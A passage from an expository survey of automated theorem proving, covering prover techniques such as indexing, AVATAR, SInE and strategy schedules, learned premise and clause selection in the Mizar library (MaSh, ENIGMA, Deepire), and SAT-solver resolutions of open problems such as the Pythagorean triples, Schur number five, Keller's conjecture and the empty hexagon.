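Tuning on known problems is harder to discount. In 2025 Vampire solved 92% of the first-order problems that were already public and 77% of the new ones, while E solved 76% and 37%. The new problems may have been harder, or tuning on the old problems may have improved the provers' results on them. Vampire showed no such drop in 2002, when it solved 59 of 63 new clause problems (94%) and 99 of 112 old ones (88%).

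### Faster lookup, splitting and axiom selection

A prover spends much of its time searching for the rewrite rules that simplify each new clause and the stored clauses that make that clause redundant. Trying a million stored clauses one by one would be too slow, so an index arranges them like the words in a dictionary. The group rules from the Knuth–Bendix example show how this works. To simplify e·a, the prover reads the term from the left, as a product whose first factor is e. That path in the index leads directly to the rule e·x = x, so the prover never checks the rules whose first factor is an inverse or another product.

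According to TPTP's *Entrants' System Descriptions*, E also stores each distinct term only once, so when it simplifies a term, the result is available wherever that term occurs. Indexing speeds up each step without changing the order of the search, so it doesn't make a prover less transparent. It can't be the main reason for Prover9's low scores, because Prover9 also uses several kinds of index.

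In 2014 Andrei Voronkov, one of Vampire's creators, introduced a method called AVATAR for clauses whose parts have no variables in common. Suppose a prover has these three:

- P(x) ∨ T(y): everyone is patient, or everyone is tall
- ¬P(a): Ada is not patient
- ¬T(b): Ben is not tall

AVATAR names the two halves of the first clause p and t, and passes "p or t" to a SAT solver. The solver picks a way to make this true, say by setting p to true. The prover then adds P(x) to its clauses and labels everything it derives from it with p. P(x) contradicts ¬P(a), so the prover sends "not p" to the solver, which sets t to true instead. The prover removes everything labelled p, adds T(y), finds that it contradicts ¬T(b), and sends "not t" to the solver. The solver cannot satisfy "p or t", "not p" and "not t" together, so the proof is complete.

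Splitting a clause helps more when its halves have more consequences. If P(x) leads to ten facts and T(y) to ten others, the whole clause can lead to as many as 120 new clauses, because every version of the first half can occur with every version of the second, while the separate halves lead to 20. Bártek and colleagues describe AVATAR as a way to hand the "propositional essence" of a problem to a tool that specializes in it. By 2023 the method was also used in Drodi, a prover written entirely by Oscar Contreras, an amateur programmer in Spain.

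SInE, a method that Kryštof Hoder developed for problems with very many axioms, chooses which axioms the prover sees at all. It assumes that rare symbols are more informative than common ones. Each axiom gets as its trigger the symbol in it that the fewest axioms mention. SInE starts from the symbols in the conjecture, selects every axiom they trigger, adds the symbols of those axioms, and repeats until nothing new comes in. Here is the problem about Ada with two more axioms:

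| Axiom | Symbols, with the number of axioms that mention them | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Ada is a logician | Ada 1, logician 4 | Ada |
| The teacher of any logician is a logician | teacher 1, logician 4 | teacher |
| Logicians are patient | logician 4, patient 1 | patient |
| Logicians are mammals | logician 4, mammal 2 | mammal |
| Whales are mammals | whale 1, mammal 2 | whale |

The conjecture that Ada is patient triggers the first and third axioms. These introduce "logician", which is too common to trigger anything, so the selection stops with exactly the two axioms the proof needs and leaves out the rule about teachers.

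SInE can also discard an axiom that the proof needs, and then even a perfect search fails. Provers therefore try several settings. Satallax, a higher-order prover, first checks whether a problem is large enough to need SInE. If so, it runs 58 modes that select axioms with different settings, instead of its usual 37 modes. SInE was especially useful in CASC's former division for large theories.

### Schedules of strategies

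E runs a portfolio of strategies, as Vampire does. Its developer, Stephan Schulz, sorts problems into classes by simple features, such as the number of clauses and whether they contain equations. He builds a schedule for each class from test results. The strategy that solves the most problems in the first time slice goes first. The next is the one that solves the most of the problems still left, and so on. An invented class of ten problems and four strategies shows how this works:

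| Strategy | Problems it solves | Added if first | Added after A | Added after A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 6 | | |
| B | 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 7, 8, 9 | 3 | 3 | |
| D | 8, 10 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The schedule is A, C, D. Strategy B is the second best by itself but never runs, because the others solve every problem it can solve. Schulz had thoroughly tested about 1,615 strategies by 2026 and kept 420 of them. Three years earlier, he had thoroughly tested about 140 and briefly tried several thousand more.

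Vampire's schedules come from Spider, which Voronkov explained in 2023 and called a secret weapon behind the prover's competition results. The schedules are in Vampire's public source code, where *Schedules.cpp* (Suda, 2017) lists strategies for each category of problem in the order the prover runs them.

Twee has no such schedule and does not tune its settings to the input problem. It always uses the same kind of term ordering and picks the next equation mainly by size. To use all eight cores, it runs the same few versions with different parameters in parallel on every problem. Even so, it solved three more problems than Vampire in 2023 and five fewer in 2025, when it was the only prover to solve seven of the equation problems. E, with its hundreds of tested strategies, solved 36 fewer than Twee that year. On equations, a good method with hand-set rules can match a large tuned portfolio.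 Part of Vampire's strength on equations comes from a goal-oriented rewriting technique that its developers adapted from Twee and that Bártek and colleagues call highly effective.

Twee and Prover9 follow hand-set rules, while E and Vampire use tuned settings. Drodi is a step further along the scale of guidance. Before each competition, it fits a simple statistical model to successful proofs to help select clauses. The model uses general features, such as how many arguments a symbol takes and how far it is from the conjecture, so the same data can serve for any problem. In 2025 Drodi solved 325 first-order theorems, 39 fewer than E. That difference is weak evidence about learning, because Drodi is one person's work and E has had decades of development.

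CSI_Enigma did better, solving 402 first-order theorems as an unranked demonstration in 2025. That was more than any ranked entrant except Vampire, though none of its proofs counted. Its team included Jan Jakubův, who helped create ENIGMA, a method for learning clause selection from earlier proofs. But CSI_Enigma also combines several reasoning methods, so the result can't be credited to learning alone.

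CASC runs complete programs and never switches off individual components, so its results cannot show why any entrant does well. For example, they cannot show how much indexing, AVATAR, axiom selection and tuning each contributed to Vampire's lead over Prover9. They do show that, up to 2025, a prover whose rules and settings a person can read beat every rival that took part.

### Who and what the competition leaves out

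The rivals were all automated provers, and CASC's list of entrants for 2025 contains no large language model. The rules do not forbid one, since systems that need special hardware can run as demonstrations on their owners' computers. But an ordinary entrant must run on a type of eight-core processor from 2016, give reproducible results, and write all its proofs in TPTP's format. A language model that writes proofs for Lean would need considerable adaptation to take part, and no CASC result up to 2025 shows how it would compare with Vampire.

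The rating limit also excludes the hardest problems. A problem that no prover has solved is rated 1.00, so it normally cannot appear in the competition. A prover therefore gains nothing in the ranking by settling an open question. If the Robbins problem had been in the library in August 1996, today's rules would have excluded it.

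## 2003 to 2021: large libraries and the first gains from learning

A prover working on the Robbins problem had three equations to use. A proof in a large formal library can use anything already proved there, but nearly all of it is irrelevant. In *MizAR 40 for Mizar 40*, Kaliszyk and Urban (2013) counted nearly 58,000 theorems and about 90,000 other formulas in the library of the proof assistant Mizar. A Mizar proof cites 12 of them on average. Mizar also uses many facts that the proof does not cite, mostly about what kind of object each term stands for, and adding these by rule raises the average to 328.

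In March 2003, Josef Urban released a translation of the Mizar library into the language of automated provers. Two years later, giving provers thousands of axioms was still usually hopeless, according to *Theorem Proving in Large Formal Mathematics as an Emerging AI Field* (2012). The number of pairs of facts that a prover might combine grows from 66 with 12 facts to about 11 billion with 150,000. Choosing the right facts, a task called premise selection, therefore matters as much as the deduction itself.

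### How a hammer works

Sledgehammer, which connects Isabelle to automated provers, is one of a class of tools called hammers. *The Isabelle ENIGMA* (2022) describes it as perhaps the most widely used strong automation in any proof assistant. Sledgehammer first selects up to a few hundred facts from the thousands available. It then translates them and the goal into a logic that the provers accept, which can mean encoding Isabelle's types and its functions that take other functions as arguments. Several provers then search for a proof at the same time.

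Isabelle accepts an outside prover's result only after it has been proved again inside Isabelle. Sledgehammer identifies which facts the outside proof used, usually a handful, and typically passes them to Metis, a small built-in prover. Metis then proves the theorem from those facts, and Isabelle's kernel checks every step. A mistake in the choice of facts, the translation or the outside prover can leave the user without a proof, but it can't add a false theorem to the library.

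Sledgehammer's original filter for choosing facts is written by hand and resembles SInE. It scores each fact by the share of its symbols that already count as relevant, with extra weight for rare symbols. In the SInE example, where the goal is "Ada is patient" and there are five axioms, "Ada is a logician" and "logicians are patient" each score one half if rarity is ignored, and the others score zero. A pass mark of 0.4 admits those two, and "logician" then counts as relevant. The filter next raises the pass mark, say to 0.6, which excludes the axioms about teachers and mammals because they now score one half or less.

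This filter does not depend on how people have used a fact before. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, a mathematician writes them as 2a and 2b and applies the distributive law to get 2(a+b). The goal refers only to sums and evenness, and a library may contain hundreds of other facts about sums.

In 2013 Daniel Kühlwein, Jasmin Blanchette, Kaliszyk and Urban added MaSh, a filter that learns from earlier proofs. One of its two simple methods, nearest neighbours, finds the earlier theorems most similar to the goal and recommends the facts their proofs used. For example, a theorem about the sum of two odd numbers shares most of its symbols with our goal, and its proof probably used the distributive law.

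Naive Bayes ranks facts using counts from earlier proofs. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 proofs used the distributive law, and that 30 of the 50 theorems proved mentioned sums and 20 mentioned evenness. The law's score for our goal is then 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.012. Suppose also that a law about unions of sets appeared in 100 proofs, but only two of the theorems proved mentioned sums and one mentioned evenness. That law scores 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.00002, so it ranks far below the distributive law even though it appeared in twice as many proofs.

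Both methods are learned, but a person can still check why they recommended a fact, either by looking up the similar theorem or by repeating the multiplication. This makes them readable learned models on the scale of guidance. MaSh did better than the original filter on large developments, and the two filters together did better still.

### The large-theory division of CASC

CASC's former division for large theories directly compared hand-written and learned axiom selection. In 2008, an entry based on SInE came first, solving 88 of 150 problems, according to TPTP's official table. Urban's MaLARea solved 52. It attempts the problems, learns from any proofs it finds which axioms tend to be useful for which goals, and then retries the unsolved problems with a new selection.

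The problems came from three sources, and the order of the provers was different on each:

| Source | Problems | SInE | Vampire | MaLARea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc (common-sense knowledge) | 50 | 46 | 50 | 9 |
| Mizar (mathematics) | 70 | 13 | 15 | 23 |
| SUMO (general concepts) | 30 | 29 | 11 | 20 |
| Total | 150 | 88 | 76 | 52 |

MaLARea lost because of the Cyc problems. On the other 100 problems, it solved 43 and SInE solved 42, and MaLARea was already well ahead on mathematics.

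MaLARea won the division in 2018, solving 876 of 5,000 problems, while Vampire came second with 757, according to Sutcliffe's *The 9th IJCAR Automated Theorem Proving System Competition*. Learning systems had much more to learn from that year. All the problems came from CakeML, a verified implementation of a programming language, and entrants received 1,000 easier problems from the same source, with 3,497 proofs. The organizers had added 5,362 axioms to problems that originally had fewer than 100 each, to test axiom selection. Entrants could attempt the problems in any order and return to the ones they had failed. MaLARea solved 828 in its first pass and another 48 in a second pass with longer time limits.

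MaLARea chose axioms with several nearest-neighbour models and searched for proofs with E. E alone solved only 458 problems. MaLARea solved more partly because it used about three of the computer's four cores, while E used half of one. Grackle, another entrant, used all four cores and developed new strategies for E on the training problems, but it solved only 379. Learning which axioms to use therefore helped much more than tuning the search on the same problems.

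Vampire's second place may understate what it could do. The previous year's winner, an older version of Vampire, stopped early because of a bug after attempting 3,553 problems. At the same success rate, it would have solved about 836 in total, much closer to MaLARea's total. But MaLARea solved 131 problems that no other system did. The division was very hard, and 4,069 of its problems went unsolved.

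### The Mizar library from 2013 to 2021

The Mizar library offers a longer record, because researchers tested their methods on the same version of it for years. In 2013 Kaliszyk and Urban ran 14 combinations of fact selector and prover in parallel, for 30 seconds each. Together they proved 40.6% of the theorems without human help. The best earlier result on the whole library was 18%, from a single method that gave Vampire the 200 facts ranked highest by naive Bayes. The best single method in 2013 reached 27.3%.

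Better training data explains part of this improvement. A person's proof often cites more than a prover needs, so selectors learn better from proofs that provers have found. Provers first proved 48% of the theorems using the facts cited in the human proofs. The researchers trained selectors on these proofs, ran the provers again with the new selections, and repeated this until the total reached 55.6%.

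One automatic proof used five facts to replace 534 lines written by people. The library already contained a mirror image of the theorem, and the prover derived the new theorem from it, while the human authors had repeated the whole argument with the necessary changes. But most of the automatic proofs were of easier theorems. Using facts chosen either by people or automatically, provers had proved about 56% of the theorems, which accounted for only 23% of the lines in the library's proofs.

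Jakubův, Chvalovský and colleagues (2023), in *MizAR 60 for Mizar 50*, repeated the evaluation after a series of experiments that ran from April 2020 to September 2021:

| Measure | 2013 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All earlier facts available, 420 seconds of processor time | 40.6% | 58.4% |
| All earlier facts available, best single method, 30 seconds | 27.3% | about 40% |
| Total proved by any method, with facts chosen by a person or a program | 56.2% | 75.5% |

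The last row counts every theorem the provers ever proved, including during many months of retraining, so no user could expect 75% from one attempt. Given the facts used in the human proof, the strongest single method proved 60% in two minutes. The comparison in the first row is slightly uneven, because the 2023 figure comes from 2,896 theorems held back from training and the newer methods used graphics processors. Most of the newer selectors could also learn from proofs that come later in the library, which the 2013 rules excluded. This probably made little difference, since when Jakubův and colleagues applied the older rule to one version of naive Bayes, the share of needed facts among its top 100 fell only from 83.5% to 82.7%.

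In 2014 Urban publicly offered to bet on several predictions about automated proving, including that 60% of the Mizar theorems would be provable automatically by 2024. The 2023 paper, which he co-wrote, describes this part of the bet as largely completed.

### ENIGMA learns to select clauses

Even with the right facts, the prover has to choose the next clause on every turn of the given-clause loop. Jakubův and Urban (2017) introduced ENIGMA, which learns to make this choice for the prover E from finished searches. Clauses that E selected and used in the proof are positive examples, and clauses that it selected but did not need are negative examples. When the prover took the oldest clause first in the Ada problem, it selected six clauses. Four belonged to the proof, and the other two, the rule about teachers and L(t(a)), would be negative examples.

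The first version of ENIGMA describes a clause by short paths through its symbols, read from the outside in, three at a time. An extra symbol at the start marks whether the statement is asserted or denied. P(a) has one path: asserted, P, a. L(t(a)) has two: asserted, L, t and then L, t, a. Training assigns a number to each path, and ENIGMA classes a clause as useful if its numbers add up to more than zero. It then computes a weight:

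weight = γ × length + 1 if the clause is useful, or + 10 if it is not

The strongest version used γ = 0.2. Suppose training has given a positive number to the path in P(a) and negative numbers to both paths in L(t(a)). Then P(a) weighs 0.2 × 2 + 1 = 1.4 and L(t(a)) weighs 0.2 × 3 + 10 = 10.6. E takes the lighter clause first, so it would process P(a), which leads towards the proof about Ada, before L(t(a)), which is about teachers.

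Jakubův and Urban tested ENIGMA on 200 algebra problems from the 2016 CASC. With three minutes per problem, a good E strategy solved 22, and the same strategy with ENIGMA solved 41. Three runs together, one of them with E's standard schedule, solved 52, while Vampire solved 47 in the same total time. Training the model took about seven seconds.

### Trees and the first neural guides

A decision tree scores a clause by applying a series of yes-or-no tests, so unlike a linear model, which adds up its evidence, it can learn that a feature is good in short clauses and bad in long ones. *ENIGMA-NG* (Chvalovský, Jakubův and colleagues, 2019) compared three kinds of model inside E on 2,078 Mizar problems, with ten seconds per problem. One was a neural network that builds a list of numbers for each symbol, combines these into numbers for each expression, and then scores the whole clause.

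| Guidance | Solved with the model choosing every clause | Solved with the model choosing about half | Speed in the shared setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| E's own rules | – | 1,086 (no model) | 100% |
| Linear model | 1,115 | 1,210 | 56% |
| 200 decision trees | 1,231 | 1,256 | 43% |
| Neural network | 1,167 | 1,197 | 7% |

The speed column compares how many clauses each version of E generated on problems where every version ran out of time. All three models did best when combined with the hand-written rules. The trees raised the number of problems solved by 15.7%, the linear model by 11.4% and the neural network by 10.2%. The network's choices were good, but it was too slow for E to benefit fully from them. Extra time helped E much less than learning did. Without a model, E solved only 1,137 problems even with five minutes for each.

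Speed had also held back an earlier attempt. In *Deep Network Guided Proof Search* (2017), Loos and colleagues trained networks on 91,877 proofs of Mizar theorems. Their networks were too slow to simply replace E's usual clause selection, as *Improving ENIGMA-Style Clause Selection While Learning From History* notes.

The linear model has about 64,000 coefficients, but only a few apply to any one clause, so a person can see why a clause ranked high. The trees are only partly readable. Each question makes sense by itself, and the most common one is about clause length, which designers of provers already believed was important. But a person would have to work through as many as nine questions in each of 200 trees to explain a single score.

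Decision trees also produced the first large gain on the whole Mizar library. In *Hammering Mizar by Learning Clause Guidance*, Jakubův and Urban (2019) used them to help a single E strategy prove 70% more theorems, 25,397 instead of 14,933. The strategy had ten seconds per theorem and was given the facts used in the human proofs. Jakubův and Urban repeatedly trained new trees on the proofs found with the previous ones.

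### Graph networks

Both the linear model and the early trees depend on the names of symbols, so they have no number for a function that a new article defines. *ENIGMA Anonymous* (2020) removed this dependence. Its graph network represents a set of clauses as a diagram, with points for clauses, expressions and symbols, and lines between those that belong together. Each point starts with a list of numbers, which the network updates in each round using the numbers of neighbouring points. After several rounds, a symbol's numbers reflect how it is used in the clauses, whatever its name.

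The network also evaluates clauses together. A formula that scores one clause at a time can't take account of whether the prover already has another clause to combine with it. In *Learning Theorem Proving Components* (Chvalovský, Jakubův and colleagues, 2021), E collects a batch of new clauses and sends it to the network with the conjecture and some clauses that E has already selected. The network then uses all of these to estimate which new clauses will be useful.

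Graph networks are slow, so later versions of ENIGMA filter clauses with faster methods first. While proving that the rational numbers between a and b come arbitrarily close to every point from a to b, E generated about 400,000 clauses. A trained model postponed 133,869 because their parent clauses seemed unlikely to combine usefully. A logical test removed 83,871 that more general clauses already covered, and decision trees filtered out another 64,364. The network scored the remaining 125,489, and the finished proof had 359 steps.

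Guided searches could also construct the objects a proof needs. Given 328 facts, ENIGMA took six seconds to prove that for every number n there is a larger prime. Its proof used the number n!+1, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n.

Jakubův and colleagues tested whether the network had learned anything general by trying it on 13,370 theorems from 242 library articles newer than the training data. More than half of these theorems contained new terms. ENIGMA proved 5,934 and E proved 3,751, a lead of 58%, compared with 56% on the older library. The patterns the network had learned therefore did not depend on particular names. But every article follows Mizar's way of writing mathematics, so this doesn't show how the network would do on problems from elsewhere.

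### A network that reads only a clause's history

Suda (2021), in *Vampire With a Brain Is a Good ITP Hammer*, took nearly the opposite approach from the graph network. His network, later called Deepire, evaluates a clause only by which axioms it came from and which inference rules produced it, not by its content.

Each well-known axiom has its own list of numbers, which training adjusts. Each inference rule has a small network that combines the lists of the clauses it uses into a list for the new clause, and another network turns that list into a score. When Vampire derives a clause from others, it has usually computed their lists already, so the new clause needs only one extra calculation, however long its derivation. In a 504-second search that found a proof of 1,193 steps, the network took only 18 seconds.

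Suda started with a Vampire strategy that proved 20,197 Mizar theorems in ten seconds each, using the facts from the human proofs. The first trained network raised this to 26,014, and two more rounds of training on the growing set of proofs raised it to 28,947, 43% more than the original strategy. E reached only 25,397 with decision trees, but it started from a much lower total. The trees added 10,464 theorems to E's total, while the network added 8,750 to Vampire's. Vampire had fewer easy theorems left to gain, so these figures don't show whether trees or neural networks are better.

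Suda also hid parts of the history to find out what the network relied on. A network trained with 1,000 axioms identified by name improved Vampire by 27.7%, while one trained without any axiom names improved it by only 5.9%. So most of what the network had learned was about particular Mizar axioms and how they combine. This helps in a library that reuses the same axioms, but it would be little use on a problem with entirely new ones.

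### What the neural networks added

Jakubův and colleagues compared the different kinds of clause guidance under one time limit, with learned fact selection for all of them. For each, they worked out the best schedule that would fit into 420 seconds on 2,896 theorems:

| Prover and clause guidance | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| E with its standard schedule | 49.4% |
| Vampire with its competition schedule | 53.0% |
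| E with strategies tuned automatically on Mizar | 54.6% |
| E with decision trees | 55.6% |
| E with graph networks | 57.7% |

These figures are slightly optimistic, because the researchers chose each schedule using results on the same theorems. The differences are still much smaller than the 70% and 43% gains of single strategies, because the other strategies in a schedule already solve many of the problems that one strategy misses. Tuned settings that a person can read came within about three percentage points of the graph networks when given seven minutes, and decision trees gained one of those points.

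The improvement since 2013 therefore owes more to other things than to neural clause selection. E's standard schedule, with no learned clause selection at all, did almost nine points better than the whole 2013 portfolio. Newer provers and faster computers account for some of this, but so does better choice of facts, where neural networks made a larger difference. The earliest of these networks go back to *DeepMath* (2016). Jakubův and colleagues measured how many of the needed facts each newer method ranked among its top 100, on theorems it had not trained on:

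| Method of choosing facts | Needed facts in the top 100 |
|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 82.9% |
| Decision trees | 83.1% |
| Graph network | 86.3% |
| Naive Bayes | 87.5% |
| Nearest neighbours and naive Bayes combined | 88.9% |
| All four combined | 91.5% |

Naive Bayes, a method simple enough to check with a calculator, beat the graph network on this measure. But a long list that contains most of the needed facts also contains many useless ones, and a prover does better with a short list. The graph network can consider how facts work together, so it can avoid picking several versions of the same fact. The same version of ENIGMA found 1,089 proofs with the graph network's selections and 870 with those made by nearest neighbours.

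## 2014 to 2025: open problems settled by specified search

People had already proved every theorem in the Mizar library before ENIGMA attempted it. During the same years, programs without any trained model, most of them SAT solvers, settled questions that nobody had been able to answer. In 2014 Boris Konev and Alexei Lisitsa used a SAT solver to prove a case of the Erdős discrepancy conjecture, which concerns sums of evenly spaced terms in sequences of 1s and −1s. In *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) answered a question for which the mathematician Ronald Graham had offered $100. They showed that the positive whole numbers cannot be divided into two parts so that neither part contains three numbers with a² + b² = c². Such a division is possible for the numbers up to 7,824, but not for those up to 7,825.

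### From a question to clauses

A SAT solver accepts only clauses about true-or-false variables, so somebody first has to write the question in that form. A problem that Issai Schur studied in the early twentieth century has a version small enough to do by hand. Can we colour the numbers 1 to 5 red and blue so that no equation a + b = c has all its numbers in one colour? (The numbers a and b may be equal.) Let r1 mean that 1 is red and ¬r1 that it is blue, and so on. Each equation gives two clauses:

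| Equation | Not all blue | Not all red |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 = 2 | r1 ∨ r2 | ¬r1 ∨ ¬r2 |
| 1 + 2 = 3 | r1 ∨ r2 ∨ r3 | ¬r1 ∨ ¬r2 ∨ ¬r3 |
| 2 + 2 = 4 | r2 ∨ r4 | ¬r2 ∨ ¬r4 |
| 1 + 3 = 4 | r1 ∨ r3 ∨ r4 | ¬r1 ∨ ¬r3 ∨ ¬r4 |
| 1 + 4 = 5 | r1 ∨ r4 ∨ r5 | ¬r1 ∨ ¬r4 ∨ ¬r5 |
| 2 + 3 = 5 | r2 ∨ r3 ∨ r5 | ¬r2 ∨ ¬r3 ∨ ¬r5 |

The solver tentatively colors 1 red. It then applies unit propagation, the rule that when all but one part of a clause are false, the remaining part must be true.

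| Clause | Result |
|---|---|
| ¬r1 ∨ ¬r2 | 2 is blue |
| r2 ∨ r4 | 4 is red |
| ¬r1 ∨ ¬r3 ∨ ¬r4 | 3 is blue |
| ¬r1 ∨ ¬r4 ∨ ¬r5 | 5 is blue |
| r2 ∨ r3 ∨ r5 | conflict, because 2, 3 and 5 are all blue |

For the numbers 1 to 4, the solver would stop after the third step with a valid colouring: 1 and 4 red, 2 and 3 blue. Adding 5 causes the conflict.

The solver then finds the guess that caused the conflict. It starts from the failed clause, r2 ∨ r3 ∨ r5, and uses resolution to replace each forced colour with the colours that forced it. The number 5 had to be blue because 1 and 4 were red, so the clause becomes ¬r1 ∨ r2 ∨ r3 ∨ ¬r4. Replacing 3, then 4, then 2 in the same way leaves ¬r1, so 1 cannot be red. The solver adds this clause to its list and propagates again. This time every colour is reversed, so 2, 3 and 5 are all red and another clause fails. This conflict doesn't depend on any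 guess, so no colouring exists.

This method is called conflict-driven clause learning, but it trains no model. The solver "learns" a statement that follows from the original clauses and that a person can read and check. In a larger problem, the solver makes many guesses before it reaches a conflict, and the learned clause rules out a combination of a few of them. For example, it could rule out 12 and 30 both being red, and the solver would never try that combination again.

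To choose its next guess, the solver keeps a counter for each variable. Every conflict adds to the counters of the variables involved and multiplies the weight of older conflicts by a fixed factor. The solver then guesses a value for the variable with the highest count, so it favours variables involved in recent conflicts. With a factor of 0.8, a conflict from ten conflicts ago counts for about 0.1 of a new one, while with 0.95 it counts for about 0.6. Heule and colleagues kept their solver's default of 0.8 but noticed that values between 0.95 and 0.99 often solved the harder parts of the Pythagorean problem about a hundred times faster.

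### Cube-and-conquer

Recent conflicts help a solver search a small part of a problem, but they are a poor guide to dividing up the whole. Cube-and-conquer therefore uses a separate program, the splitter, to break the problem into cases called cubes. Each cube is a list of assumptions, such as "5 is red and 13 is blue". A clause-learning solver then works on each case, and thousands of processors can share the work because the cases are independent.

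The splitter tests a variable before splitting on it. In a colouring problem, it colours a number red, propagates the consequences, and measures how much tighter the remaining clauses become. It then does the same with blue and multiplies the two scores. A number that scores 10 for each colour gets 100, while one that scores 19 and 1 gets 19, so this method favours numbers that make both cases easier.

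For the Pythagorean problem, the splitter produced a million cases and later split them into billions. On one randomly chosen case of the million, cube-and-conquer took 228 seconds and clause learning alone took 1,373. Across all the cases, cube-and-conquer was on average about twice as fast as splitting alone.

### Four results

In *Schur Number Five*, Heule (2017) solved Schur's problem for five colours. A valid colouring exists for the numbers 1 to 160 but not for 1 to 161. The four-colour answer, 44, had been known since the 1960s.

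Brakensiek, Heule and colleagues (2019), in *The Resolution of Keller's Conjecture*, used a solver to settle the last open case of a conjecture from 1930. Keller conjectured that when equal cubes fill a space of any dimension without gaps or overlaps, two of them must share a complete face. By 2002 mathematicians had proved the conjecture for up to six dimensions and disproved it for eight or more. The solver showed that it is true in dimension seven.

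Heule and Scheucher (2024) proved in *Happy Ending* that any 30 points in the plane, with no three on a line, include six that form a convex hexagon with none of the other points inside. Another researcher had already found 29 such points without a hexagon of this kind.

The figures below are in processor time, where one CPU hour is one core running for an hour. The earlier estimates come from the researchers' first attempts with more general methods.

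| Problem | Cost with more general methods | Final cost | Size of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythagorean triples | about 300,000 CPU hours | 35,000 CPU hours | almost 200 terabytes |
| Schur, five colours | many decades of CPU time | 14 CPU years | 2.18 petabytes, compressed |
| Keller, dimension seven | a few CPU years | 43 CPU hours | 224 gigabytes for a larger version |
| Empty hexagon | about 1,000 CPU years | 2 CPU years | 180 terabytes |

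The Keller figures are for the smallest formula that settles the question. Brakensiek and colleagues also solved two larger formulas, which depend on fewer earlier results, for a total of 202 CPU hours.

### Where people saved the time

Much of the reduction in search came from removing symmetry. In the five-colour Schur problem, swapping colours doesn't affect whether a colouring is valid, so a naive solver explores the same possibilities up to 120 times. The numbers 1 and 2 must have different colours because 1 + 1 = 2, so Heule assigned the first colour to 1 and the second to 2. Since two colours are not enough for the numbers 1 to 5, at least one of 3, 4 and 5 needs a third colour, and Heule added clauses that fix which number gets it.

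Keller's conjecture took a longer argument. Mathematicians had already reduced it to a question about lists of seven digits from 0 to 5, each giving the position of one cube. Two lists are compatible if they differ by exactly 3 in some place, so that the cubes do not overlap, and differ in at least one other place, so that they do not share a face. The conjecture fails in dimension seven only if there are 128 mutually compatible lists. Brakensiek and colleagues proved by hand that any such collection can be rearranged to include 0000000, 3100000 and a list that begins with 34 and ends with 111. Their proof used the fact that the conjecture holds in dimension six, which a solver cannot find in the clauses. Fixing these digits and removing more symmetries by program cut the computation from a few CPU years to less than two days on one core.

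The main improvement on the hexagon problem was a better description of it. The points could be anywhere in the plane, so Heule and Scheucher dropped the coordinates and recorded only whether, for every three points taken from left to right, the third lies above or below the line through the first two. This is enough to tell whether six points form an empty hexagon. Their original clauses checked all 20 triangles among each set of six points, but they noticed that the solver was discarding some of these checks. The checks were redundant because if six points form a convex hexagon and one particular triangle inside it is empty, there must be an empty hexagon somewhere, since any point in one of the outer triangles can replace a corner to give a smaller hexagon. Using this fact, along with some helper variables, cut the time for a sample case from 243 seconds to 39.

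A person even had to choose how to split the problem into cases. On an easier problem with 24 points, Heule and Scheucher expected a single run without splitting to take about 1,000 CPU hours. An existing splitting program would have raised this to about 10,000. Their split into 7,393 cases took 231 hours, while an overly fine split into 312,418 cases took 607 hours.

These programs used hand-set rules, and finding good ones took experiments. For the Pythagorean problem, Heule and colleagues tuned three constants in the splitter by hand to 8, 550 and 25, whereas the best known values for random formulas were 0.1, 25 and 3.3. Like the settings in Vampire's schedules, these numbers are easy to read but were chosen only because they worked.

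### Checking proofs that nobody can read

When a SAT solver finds a colouring, anyone can check it quickly. When it reports that none exists, it has to supply a certificate, a record that a simpler program can check. The usual certificate lists the learned clauses in order. To check a clause, the checker assumes that it is false and propagates until it reaches a conflict. For the numbers 1 to 5, the whole certificate has two lines: ¬r1 and the empty clause. (Certificates for larger problems also allow another kind of step, which covers the removal of symmetry.)

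The Schur certificate contains trillions of clauses. Heule, Kullmann and Marek call such proofs "from a human point of view, a giant heap of random information". They could not distribute their own 200-terabyte proof, so they published a 68-gigabyte list of the cases. Anyone can use the list to regenerate the proof in about 13,000 CPU hours and check it in another 16,000.

The first check of the Pythagorean result used an ordinary program, which could itself have contained a mistake. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a second check by a formally verified program, one with a machine-checked proof of its own correctness. Solving the cases again took 508 CPU days. Converting the certificate to a more detailed format took 871 and checking it took 2,608, so these two steps together used almost seven times as much CPU time as the search.

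That ratio fell quickly. For the Schur problem, conversion and verified checking took 36 CPU years, compared with 14 for the search. For Keller's conjecture, they took less time than the search. By 2024 the solver could write the detailed format directly, and a verified checker running on another core kept up with it, so Heule and Scheucher did not have to store the 180 terabytes.

Like a proof assistant's kernel, the checker does not verify that its input describes the original problem. For the Pythagorean triples this was a small risk, since 19 lines of code generate the clauses. The hexagon problem was riskier because the clauses depended on several geometric arguments that Heule and Scheucher had only sketched. In *Formal Verification of the Empty Hexagon Number*, Subercaseaux, Nawrocki and colleagues (2024) filled the gaps and proved in Lean that the clauses settle the question. They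 then solved from scratch the formula that their verified program produced, which took 25,876.5 CPU hours on different hardware. In the 2019 work on Keller's conjecture, the argument that fixed the first digits was proved only on paper.

### Twenty-two million small questions

The Equational Theories Project, which Terence Tao proposed in September 2024, tested specified search on millions of short problems. It concerns sets with one operation, written ∘, that combines any two elements into one. A law is an equation that holds for all elements, such as x∘y = y∘x. The participants listed the 4,694 simplest laws, those that use ∘ at most four times, and asked, for each ordered pair, whether every operation that obeys the first law also obeys the second. By April 14, 2025, they had answered all 22,028,942 questions and checked the answers in Lean.

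About 37% of the implications are true, but few of these needed a separate proof. If x = y∘z for all x, y and z, for example, every element equals the same product, so the set can have only one element, and every law holds in it. According to *The Equational Theories Project*, 1,496 of the laws force the set to have one element. Each of them implies all 4,694 laws, which accounts for about 7.0 million of the 8.2 million true implications (counting each law as implying itself). Many others follow from chaining implications together or from reversing the order of every product in a known implication. Only 10,657 needed a direct proof, so the project solved far fewer different problems than the figure of 22 million suggests.

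Automated provers handled these direct proofs well. The Equational Theories Project's *Using the Vampire theorem prover* reports 1,775 implications proved with Vampire, and a program converted each proof into Lean steps.

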